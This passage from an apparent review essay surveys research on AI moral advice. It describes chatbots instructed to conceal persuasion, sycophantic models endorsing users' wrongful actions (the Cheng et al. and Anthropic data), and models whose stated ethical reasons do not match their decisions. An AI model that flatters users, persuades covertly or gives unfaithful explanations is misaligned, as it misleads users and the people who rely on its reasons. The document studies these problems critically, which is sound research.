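In the petition experiments, too, the researchers told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. Some of the strategies would probably have worked even if the chatbots had disclosed them. A chatbot that helps the woman plan when to sign could tell her that the plan is meant to stop her forgetting, and it would still help her. Another strategy, which increased signing by 20.6 points, led people through a series of small commitments so that signing would seem the only consistent thing to do. Someone who understood this might feel freer to say no.

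By this standard, telling people what their donations achieve is legitimate persuasion as long as the facts are right, but users may not be able to tell whether they are. In the experiments on political views by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people thought the speaker had made things up (r = 0.05). A donor therefore has to rely on the developers and the charity to keep the chatbot's claims accurate.

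Even an honest appeal does not always improve the donor's moral behaviour. A pensioner who gives away the money she needs for heating because a chatbot described a charity's work well has not made a good choice, even though the charity gains. A larger donation is better evidence of moral improvement when the donor can afford it, gives for reasons that are true and would still approve of the decision later.

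Researchers could test the last of these conditions. After the donation, they could tell people exactly how the chatbot had tried to persuade them and offer to return the money privately, so that nobody would be embarrassed to accept. If most people let the donation stand, that would suggest the chatbot had helped them do something they endorsed. If many took the money back, the extra donations would look more like the result of manipulation.

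## Machines that tell users they are right

The chatbots in the donation and dilemma experiments tried to change people's minds, but commercial chatbots tend to agree with their users, even when the user has behaved badly. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. It undermines the case for moral advisers, because people already judge their own conduct leniently and an adviser with no stake in the matter ought to correct for that. An adviser that sides with whoever is asking strengthens the bias and makes the user's lenient judgment look like an outside opinion.

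Language models can come to tell users they are right without anyone intending it, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose a man writes that he walked out of his sister's wedding after a quarrel, and asks whether he was wrong. One answer tells him he had every right to leave, and another tells him his sister deserves an apology. If people in his position rate the first answer higher, training on their ratings makes such answers more likely, and his sister doesn't get to rate either answer. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of training on what users prefer. Companies also have a commercial reason to leave the tendency alone, because they gain when satisfied users come back.

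### How often chatbots side with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models thousands of messages in which people described something they had done or might do, and counted how often the answers endorsed the action. The Decoder describes one case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted human answer was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and added that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

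| Messages | Number | Humans endorsed the action | Models endorsed the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than humans |
| Posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. It is unclear whether they mean percentage points, but their chart for the general requests suggests that they do, because it shows each model's difference from the human rate of 39%. The increase for those requests was 48%, which means the models endorsed about 87% of the actions if the figure is in percentage points, or about 58% if it is a relative increase. The preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives slightly different figures,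 50% overall and 47% for the general requests.

These rates also leave out answers that took no explicit position, because human checkers could not classify them reliably. The typical model took an explicit position on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. If none of its other answers approved of the act, a model with the average rate would have endorsed about a tenth of the harmful acts, not 47%. But the preprint reports that models still endorsed actions far more often than humans did when the unclear answers were counted in other ways. The Reddit result doesn't have this problem, because the models had to give only a verdict. It is also the most worrying result for a moral adviser, since the models sided with the writer in half the cases where the forum had sided with someone else.

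Meng objects that the human answers came from strangers, and that people also flatter one another in real life. As Simanaitis (2026) reports in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the role people expect the machine to play. They had compared the machine with people who had no stake in the dispute, and they found similar results when they compared it with paid online workers. They accept that friends might answer differently.

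Disinterested strangers are a fair standard for judging a chatbot's moral advice, because advocates of moral advisers promise something more impartial than a loyal friend. A chatbot that tells a man he was right to leave the wedding may still be no worse than his usual source of advice, since his best friend might well tell him the same.

### Being told that one is right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer in one of four Reddit disputes. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply telling them they were in the right or in the wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants were told it came from a person or an AI.

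In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought they were in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing something about themselves. The table shows how the flattering replies changed these ratings, compared with the disapproving ones.

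| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply from "person" or "AI" | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The preprint reports only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 participants. The published paper adds the experiment on the source of the reply, which found that flattery influenced people about as much whether they thought it came from a human or a machine. A warm tone made no significant difference to these ratings either.

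All of these ratings measure judgements and intentions. The closest measure of conduct is the letter that participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of letters written after disapproving replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after flattering replies. But nobody received the letters, so apologising had no consequences for the participants. The researchers did not check whether anyone in the third experiment contacted the person they had quarrelled with.

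Being more willing to apologise is not always an improvement. A woman whose partner blames her for everything may need to hear that she did nothing wrong. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem because the forum's consensus was that the writer was at fault. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and the disapproving chatbot had been instructed to condemn everyone.

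### Leaving out the other person

Flattering replies mentioned the other person in the conflict significantly less often than disapproving ones, and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may explain why people became less willing to make amends. The man who left the wedding might have felt differently if the chatbot had prompted him to think about his sister's feelings, for example by asking what she told her guests.

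This finding about the wording of the replies was exploratory. A reply that tells someone he was wrong almost has to mention the person he wronged, and the researchers did not vary how much a reply said about the other person while keeping its verdict the same. They therefore cannot tell whether leaving that person out caused the effect.

A later result makes the explanation less certain. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The difference between the effects of flattering and disapproving chatbots may therefore be partly due to the disapproval.

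### Better than no advice?

The disapproving replies may have made people more willing to admit fault, or the flattering ones may have made them less willing. In the live conversations, the average rating for feeling in the right was about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after flattery. If people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 5.2, the whole difference came from disapproval, and if they would have averaged 4.2, it all came from flattery.

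Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that received no advice or a group that received neutral advice. They explain that they left out the neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results are good evidence that a flattering adviser is worse than a disapproving one at getting people to consider an apology, but not that a disapproving adviser is better than none.

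*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group that received no advice. Its 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, most of them with real money at stake. Some were moral decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more flattering one or went straight to their decision.

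The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's first leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. Compared with people who had no conversation, those who first leaned towards a higher choice ended up 0.113 standard deviations lower, and those who first leaned towards a lower choice ended up 0.103 higher. The gap between the two groups narrowed by 0.216. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap narrowed by only 0.033, which was not statistically significant. The results for moral tasks did not differ significantly from those for other tasks.

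Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering chatbot raises points its user has overlooked, and that these points had more effect than the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

This is evidence that mildly sycophantic advice can be better than none, but it is weak evidence about quarrels, because someone deciding how to divide $3 has not yet wronged anybody and so has no past behaviour to defend. The researchers expect that flattery could do more harm where a person's identity or self-image is involved. In the giving task, moving away from a first leaning could also mean that stingy people gave more and generous people gave less.

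The effects of longer use are less reassuring. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, most participants discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. The flattering chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and people reported stronger intentions to act on it. Its users ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others.

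Researchers could use real disputes to test whether an honest adviser improves people's behaviour. Independent judges would read both sides of each dispute and decide who was at fault. The researchers would then assign the people involved to an honest adviser, a flattering one or none, and ask the other party a month later whether they had received an apology. A good adviser should increase apologies from people at fault without increasing them from people who had done nothing wrong.

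### What developers measure

Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, and companies have released many more since. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear (quoted in Willison, 2026).

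These criteria set a standard for how an adviser should treat a user who is in the wrong. By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A user's self-serving account is most likely to affect someone else when the subject is relationships. Anthropic also reports that its model Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often in relationship guidance as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and that it also improved on other subjects.

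The reduction suggests that training can make a model less sycophantic, but the company was measuring its own product. Its 25% is also not comparable with the 51% for the Reddit posts, because many people who ask about a relationship have done nothing wrong, and it may be right to agree with them. The criteria assess how frank the adviser is, not whether it is right about who should apologise.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the considerations each model gave for and against what the user was leaning towards. Every model gave more for than against. There was no significant trend since 2024, so commercial pressure seems to have kept models agreeable without making them steadily more so. This measure differs from Anthropic's criteria for frankness, so a model could mostly give arguments for the user's view and still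 push back enough to count as frank.

### Whether people would choose to be contradicted

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. In the live conversations and one of the imagined conflicts, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering model again. Some called the model "objective" or "fair", although its replies only echoed their own view.

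Disapproval is a harsh alternative to flattery, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people a wider choice. Each person described a personal situation, had short conversations about it with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and picked one to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

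Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern for everyday tasks. People gave an objective AI lower ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust than an ordinary one, but rated the ordinary one about the same as two sycophantic versions. These results suggest that many people are content with how much chatbots already agree with them and would dislike less agreement. A company that made its chatbot much more critical would probably lose some users to a competitor.

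Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps people discount a chatbot's flattery. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot less, but it had no significant effect on how right they felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, but warning people about a flattering chatbot is clearly a poor substitute for giving them a better adviser.

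An adviser can contradict a user warmly. In the experiment that varied tone, the flattering reply had a smaller advantage in moral trust when both replies were warm. An adviser could tell the man that anyone would have been hurt by what his sister said, while still telling him that walking out of her wedding was unfair to her.

Almost half the people in the three-way choice also preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them, even though they were dealing with a problem of their own when they chose. More might do so if they chose before a quarrel began, just as people who instructed an agent in advance often held to fairer rules. But people who choose a critical adviser in advance can usually still switch it off when it tells them to apologise.

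## Machines that can give reasons and answer for decisions

When a man walks out of his sister's wedding, she can ask him why, tell him his reason is poor and expect an apology. Much of moral life consists of exchanges like this, and people behave better partly because they may have to explain themselves. Machines now help make decisions that people would once have had to explain, such as who gets medical treatment first. Cave and colleagues argue that a machine that could state its ethical reasons would fit better into such exchanges, because people could challenge its reasons and demand redress if the reasons were unsatisfactory.

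People who use the machine would also have to answer for its reasons. If a hospital's system states that it ranks patients for surgery by pain and disability, a consultant who wants to move a donor's friend up the list has to claim that the friend is in more pain, and a colleague can check that claim.

Reasons matter less where results are easy to measure. Cave and colleagues give the example of a system that only recommends patients for one cancer treatment. If fewer patients die or suffer from untreated tumours or unnecessary treatment, doctors have good grounds to trust the system even if it explains nothing. But a system that managed every treatment decision in a hospital would have to choose between groups of patients. Death rates could not show whether it had chosen fairly, so people would have to judge it partly by its reasons.

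### A place on the waiting list

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to decide the order in which patients get hip replacements. The model ranks a retired bus driver below an electrician. The reason it gives is that they are in similar pain, but the electrician cannot work until he has the operation. The driver objects that he looks after his wife, who has dementia, and can no longer help her out of bed.

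| Step | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The system ranks the electrician higher | A fixed points table is enough, unless the relevant needs are too varied to list in advance |
| Stated reason | Similar pain, but the electrician cannot work | A record of the points, or ethical reasoning if the system weighed the needs itself |
| Challenge | The driver says that caring for his wife is work too | Ethical reasoning, by a person or a machine, about whether unpaid care should count |
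| Correction | The hospital counts care and ranks the patients again | Someone with authority to change the rule, and records that identify other carers |
| Amends | The hospital apologises and pays for help at home until the operation | An institution with money and responsibility for the decision |

The hospital could have used its records alone to settle a complaint that the driver's file gave the wrong age, but to answer his actual objection, someone has to ask why work counted. If it counted because other people depend on it, the same reason covers his wife. A language model might well make this connection, and it could consider objections from thousands of patients whom no consultant has time to hear.

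But a model that ranks patients should not make the final decision on complaints about its rankings. A model that tends to agree with whoever is talking to it would move articulate patients up the list, ahead of those who never complain.

Most of the steps don't require a machine that reasons about ethics. A published points table, accurate files and an appeals panel would give the driver most of what he needs. Ethical reasoning helps when patients' circumstances vary too much for any table to cover, but only if the machine acts on the reasons it gives.

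### Whether the stated reason decided the case

If a system ranks a driver lower because of his age but gives a reason about his wife, he will waste his appeal arguing about her. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what produced the decision. They can test this by changing the details of a case and checking whether the system then decides as its stated reason implies.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a slightly different question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

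Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 84% with them, the gain is 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations helped the predictors more than other models' explanations of the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanations contain information about how it decides.

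Moral dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare produced the smallest average gain of the seven subjects tested, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. With a gain of 6%, an observer who would otherwise have made 80 correct predictions out of 100 would make about 81.

Across all the subjects, 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle had not decided the case, so arguing with the model about it would not have addressed the basis for its choice.

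Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance. But when the researchers questioned two of the models repeatedly, chance explained less than half of the shortfall in faithfulness.

The reasons a model gives also depend on whether it gives them before or after deciding. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. When models reasoned before deciding, their reasons were more often about duties and fairness. When they decided first and explained afterwards, their reasons were more often about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. Both kinds of reason may be true, since a decision can have both kinds of support, and a model may decide differently if it reasons first. Even so, a hospital should keep the reasoning a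 model produced before a ranking and not rely only on an explanation written afterwards for a patient who complains.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the justifications and choices of 13 models in six classic dilemmas. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through social expectations and rules, to abstract principles. For most models, the justification broadly matched the choice. But some models' justifications appealed to abstract principles while their choices matched what someone concerned with rules or approval would choose. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

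More encouragingly, models can disclose what swayed them. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added information to dilemmas to push models towards saving one group. When a model chose the smaller group under this influence and its reasoning gave a clear main rationale, it usually cited the added information. However, one model argued for one option and picked the other, apparently because it had confused the two.

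### Whether a correction changes the decision

Patients often challenge a decision by supplying a missing fact. Suppose the system's stated reason for ranking the driver lower is that his file doesn't mention pain at night, and his doctor then adds it. If the ranking doesn't change, the driver has reason to suspect that it was based on something else, though the new fact may have been too small to affect it.

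Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open models answering general-knowledge questions. Each model stated what was missing from the description of an option it had rejected. Rastogi then added either a sentence supplying that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The relevant sentence changed the model's choice significantly more often than the irrelevant one in only one of three sets of tests. In an earlier trial, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the "missing" fact was already in the description. These models are a poor guide to what a current hospital system would do, but the hospital could run the same test on its own system before letting patients rely on it.

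People's stated reasons are unreliable too. A judge whose ruling was partly due to a bad mood will still cite the law, but her reasons are useful because she has to apply them in later cases. A hospital could treat a machine's reasons as commitments in the same way. For example, the stated reason for a ranking might be that the ability to work decides between patients in similar pain. Even if that reason began as a rationalisation, staff could protect patients by checking the next hundred rankings against it and correcting any that break it.

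The driver sees only his own ranking, so he cannot make this check himself, and a false justification could persuade him. Cave and colleagues warn that people could use a machine's convincing ethical explanations to make others accept serious wrongs. A hospital that secretly favoured likely donors could have its system write each patient a sympathetic paragraph about clinical need. Patients would then be worse off than with no explanation, because they would be less likely to complain. An outside auditor could expose the practice by submitting pairs of invented patients who differ only in wealth.

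Cave and colleagues also expect that some decisions may become too complex for people to follow, such as those affecting very many lives over a long time. The machine could explain such a decision only by grossly simplifying it, as an adult does for a small child. People could challenge the simplified version, but they would not know whether their objection applied to the real decision.

### Whether a machine can apologise

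The hospital's system could write the driver a well-worded apology in seconds. Many people would doubt that it was a real apology, since the machine feels no remorse. Cave and colleagues point out that states and corporations also seem to apologise, although they presumably have no feelings either. They suggest this works because a corporation can offer its property as reparation and consists of people who may feel remorse on its behalf. A machine has no property and no members, but they think a suitable social or legal framework might allow the machine, its owners or its designers to apologise.

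Someone who apologises normally explains what went wrong, accepts responsibility and commits to doing better. A machine could do the first part well, for example by telling the driver that it had counted paid work and ignored the care he gives his wife. That is more informative than a letter expressing regret for any inconvenience. But the machine loses nothing by accepting responsibility, and it can promise to do better only if the people who control it change the rule.

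The comparison with corporations therefore supports having the hospital apologise and attach the machine's account of the error. If the hospital let its system apologise alone, the manager who approved the ranking rule would not have to face the driver, and might then take less care over the next rule.

### Machines that check whether people follow the rules

A machine can also hold people to account by checking whether they follow rules that others have made. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of how consumers react to an AI in this role. In the first four, participants read about a company that had put either an AI or a human in charge of checking its ethical standards, for example in its factories. They also read that the company or its executives stood to gain financially from lower standards. They then rated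 how likely they were to buy from the company on a scale from 1 to 7. When the company was a bank, the rating also included how appropriate they found the monitor's actions.

| Company and monitor | Participants | AI monitor | Human monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Bank | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| Athletic shoes, nothing known about the monitor's past | 601, including the row below | 4.85 | 4.53 |
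| Athletic shoes, monitor had put profit before ethics | Included above | 3.49 | 3.19 |

Nyilasy and colleagues think people prefer the AI because they don't suspect it of ulterior motives. In the bank study, participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.02 and the human's at 4.36. The researchers therefore expected the AI to lose its advantage when participants learned that the monitor had previously put profit before ethics. Both monitors lost support, but the gap between them hardly changed. Participants still attributed worse motives to the human, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but it doesn't provide the extra support the researchers had designed the study to find.

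The fifth study asked 302 people to rate whether an AI or a human would lead to more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher numbers favoured the AI. The average was 46.9 for applying existing rules on the treatment of workers, and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. People were therefore more willing to accept an AI as a monitor than as a moral decision-maker. But even for monitoring, the average was slightly below the midpoint, so they did not prefer the AI overall.

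The AI may have done better in the earlier studies because the humans it was compared with had a conflict of interest. In the first study, for example, the human monitor was one of the company's own executives. An independent inspector would be a fairer comparison. A company also chooses its AI monitor, sets it up and can ignore its warnings, so greed can still affect the process even though the machine has none.

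None of these studies measured whether anyone followed the rules more closely or bought anything. A monitor might reassure customers even if it never catches a supplier using forced labour. A company could test whether AI monitoring improves compliance by randomly assigning factories to AI or human monitoring, then sending inspectors who don't know which kind each factory has.

### One set of values in many places

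If a hundred hospitals used the same ranking system, correcting it after the driver's complaint would help carers in all of them, but a questionable value judgement in the system would also affect them all. Cave and colleagues warn of "value imperialism", in which one group, such as the programmers, imposes its values on everyone else through a widely used machine, perhaps unintentionally.

Value pluralism, the view that there are many moral values and that they cannot all be reduced to a single one such as happiness, gives a further reason for concern. Cave and colleagues express the dispute mathematically. Monists, who believe in one basic value, think that all possible actions have a total ordering, so that for any two actions, either one is better or they are equally good. Pluralists think the ordering is only partial, so nobody can rank some pairs of actions.

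The driver and the electrician might be such a pair. One operation would restore a family's income and the other would let a man care for his wife, and there may be no common scale for comparing these goods. The system still has to put one patient first. If pluralists are right, it does so without having found that one good matters more, and a hundred hospitals using the system would all make the same choice.

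Uniformity can be good. Patients can reasonably complain if their place in the queue depends on which town they live in, even if each town's rule is defensible. The case for uniform advice is weaker for decisions such as how to divide an inheritance or care for an ageing parent, where families can follow different values without treating anyone unfairly.

Kidney allocation shows how far models' values can differ from the public's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes disagreement and hesitation as widespread in experiments on such choices. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce gave 12 models cases from an earlier study of people. Two patients needed a kidney, and one had a history of behaviour such as heavy drinking or smoking. The models and the people rated this patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out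 of 5. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random and answered that it was unfair to let the behaviour decide.

Many ethicists would agree with the models' answer. Choosing at random means taking a position on whether behaviour should count, even though it may look neutral. If hospitals adopted the models' answer, that position could become standard practice without anyone having to defend it to the people who disagree. More reasoning is unlikely to remove the difference between the models' answers and people's. When Hosseini and colleagues let models reason at length before answering, most came closer to people's views on responsibility, but their allocations, if anything, became more random.

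Kasat and colleagues also found a narrow range of moral arguments in models' answers. Across the 13 models they tested, 86% of answers relied on the abstract principles of Kohlberg's two highest stages, while the researchers put the typical human figure at about 20%. However, people can appeal to the same principle and reach opposite conclusions, as two defenders of human dignity may do over assisted dying, so the result is better evidence of a narrow range of arguments than of a narrow range of opinions. The 86% figure also depends on other language models having classified the answers correctly.

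Neither team studied users, so their results don't show that people's opinions are becoming more alike. Experiments described earlier give some reason to expect that they will. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots moved people towards whichever principles they argued for, and an ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. But these conversations were brief, and people in everyday life also hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots. To test this, researchers would have to follow many users of the same model for months and compare the spread of their opinions with the spread among similar people who did not use it.

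Designers can reply that one machine could present several views, as Volkman and Gabriels' quarrelling mentors would. This is a good reply for advice if the designers choose the views fairly and give each one its best arguments. It doesn't settle the waiting list, because the hospital can't give the same operation to both men. People have to deal with their disagreement about the list before the machine ranks anyone. Cave and colleagues note that societies already use votes, courts and public consultation to reach workable compromises that people can accept as legitimate even when they dislike the result. A hospital board could consult patients on whether unpaid care should count as work, then have the machine apply the answer and explain it.

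A machine could also help people find where they disagree, as the Andersons hoped their framework for scoring duties would. Hosseini and colleagues asked separately whether a patient is responsible for drinking, for the resulting illness and for being denied a kidney, and then asked who should receive the kidney. If the members of an ethics committee answered these questions before meeting, they could spend the meeting on the ones they disagreed about.

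## Whether relying on ethical machines weakens moral skill and responsibility

A hospital that lets a machine rank its patients still needs people who can tell when the ranking is unfair. There may be fewer such people as machines take over more moral decisions. Staff could lose the ability to judge, or never acquire it, and they could also stop seeing the decisions as their responsibility. A nurse who can't tell whether a patient has really made up his mind needs practice, but practice won't be enough if she can already tell and still leaves the matter to a robot. She then needs a reason to treat the patient as her responsibility.

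### A nurse and a care robot

Cave and colleagues base their worry on the "automation paradox", which they take from the writer Tim Harford. The paradox is that labour-saving machines can leave people less able to do the work when the machines fail. Cave and colleagues apply this to their care robot, which decides how far to press patients to take their medicine.

Suppose a newly qualified nurse dislikes arguments and gives in too quickly when a patient refuses his tablets. On a ward without a robot, a senior colleague would notice within weeks. But if a robot deals with refusals on her ward, nobody discovers her weakness.

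She did learn some things in training, such as how a frightened patient sounds different from one who has made a decision. But she now hears few refusals, and after some years she is out of practice. Cave and colleagues argue that moral reasoning is a skill, since adults spend years teaching it to children and medical schools teach it to doctors. They conclude that it can fade like other skills. They mention Harford's example of what lack of practice can do, the crash of Air France Flight 447 after its pilots responded badly to a stall.

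Suppose a robot handles patients' refusals of medication and calls a nurse only when a case is beyond its programming. One night it calls her about a man with early dementia who is refusing the heart tablets he has taken for twenty years. His son says his father has talked for months about letting nature take its course, but his daughter wants the nurse to crush the tablets into his yoghurt. This would be hard even for a nurse who dealt with refusals on every shift, and she hasn't dealt with one since the spring. A better robot would make her position worse in one respect, because it would call her less often and only for harder cases.

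Patients might still do better with the robot overall. In an invented example, the ward has 180 routine refusals a year and 20 hard ones. A nurse who handles them all judges 90% of the routine cases and 70% of the hard ones correctly. If the robot takes over the routine cases, it gets 95% of them right, but the nurse's accuracy on the hard ones falls to 50%.

| Who decides | Mistakes in routine cases | Mistakes in hard cases | All mistakes |
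|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse decides every case | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| The robot decides routine cases and the nurse decides hard ones | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The robot prevents nine routine mistakes but leads to four more mistakes in hard cases. The ward is worse off only if a mistake in a hard case does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a routine one. That is quite possible, since a routine mistake may be only one missed dose.

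Formosa and Ryan write that it would be "morally perverse" to reject better decision-makers just so that people can keep making worse choices themselves, but they also think letting moral skill disappear would be a mistake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point to a loss that the table leaves out. Aristotle held that gaining moral understanding through practice is part of living well, and if he was right, the nurse is worse off even when her patients are not. This is a weak reason to keep the robot off the ward, because patients' health would suffer for the sake of her development, but it is a better reason for her not to ask a chatbot how to treat her own friends.

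### When technology could strengthen moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls this kind of loss "moral deskilling" and applies the term to soldiers. Like some philosophers who criticise deference, she holds that virtue takes practice. Her reason is that it depends on skills, such as knowing whom to tell the truth, when and how much. A person with such skills can still lack virtue if she doesn't use them reliably or uses them for the wrong reasons, but without them her good intentions will often go wrong. Soldiers who leave decisions about force to autonomous weapons would lose the practice through which they learn restraint.

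Vallor thinks this danger would remain even if a person supervised the weapons and could intervene. The same danger seems to remain when a nurse supervises a robot. A beginner can learn a lot from watching someone else handle a refusal, but she doesn't have to decide what to say or live with the result.

Vallor says that whether automation causes deskilling is an empirical question, and that the answer depends on how people use a particular technology. Automated machine tools devalued machinists' skills, but computers freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them more demanding work. In an earlier paper, *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), she considers when robots might deprive caregivers of the moral goods of caring and when they might sustain or enrich caregiving.

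To help a nurse's moral skill, technology has to take over work that leaves her less time to practise it, and she must still make enough decisions of her own and find out how they turned out. A robot that lifted patients and fetched linen would probably help, because she would have more time to sit with a patient who is afraid of his tablets, but one that talked to patients while she changed the beds would harm her skill.

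Bauer and Hermann (2022) note that caregivers who work with robots have to delegate some moral responsibilities to them and share others with them, which requires caregivers to refine their existing moral skills and perhaps develop new ones. For example, a nurse might have to judge which patients would find it humiliating to have a machine plead with them.

### Doctors who got used to AI

A loss of skill is easier to measure when the task is to find something physical. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can help by pointing out suspicious areas. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how well doctors found adenomas without this help once they had become used to it.

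The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* reports on a study of 1,443 examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres began to use AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. According to the HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In an analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI, so changes in age or sex are unlikely to explain the result.

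Workload might explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, and hurried doctors may miss more. The researchers compared an earlier period with a later one, so other changes between them could also have contributed. The evidence from colonoscopy is also mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, describes their findings as a "reassuring signal".

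Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). A doctor used to having a machine point things out may have become worse at recognising adenomas, in which case she would need retraining. But she may just look less carefully, and then a reminder that the machine is off might be enough.

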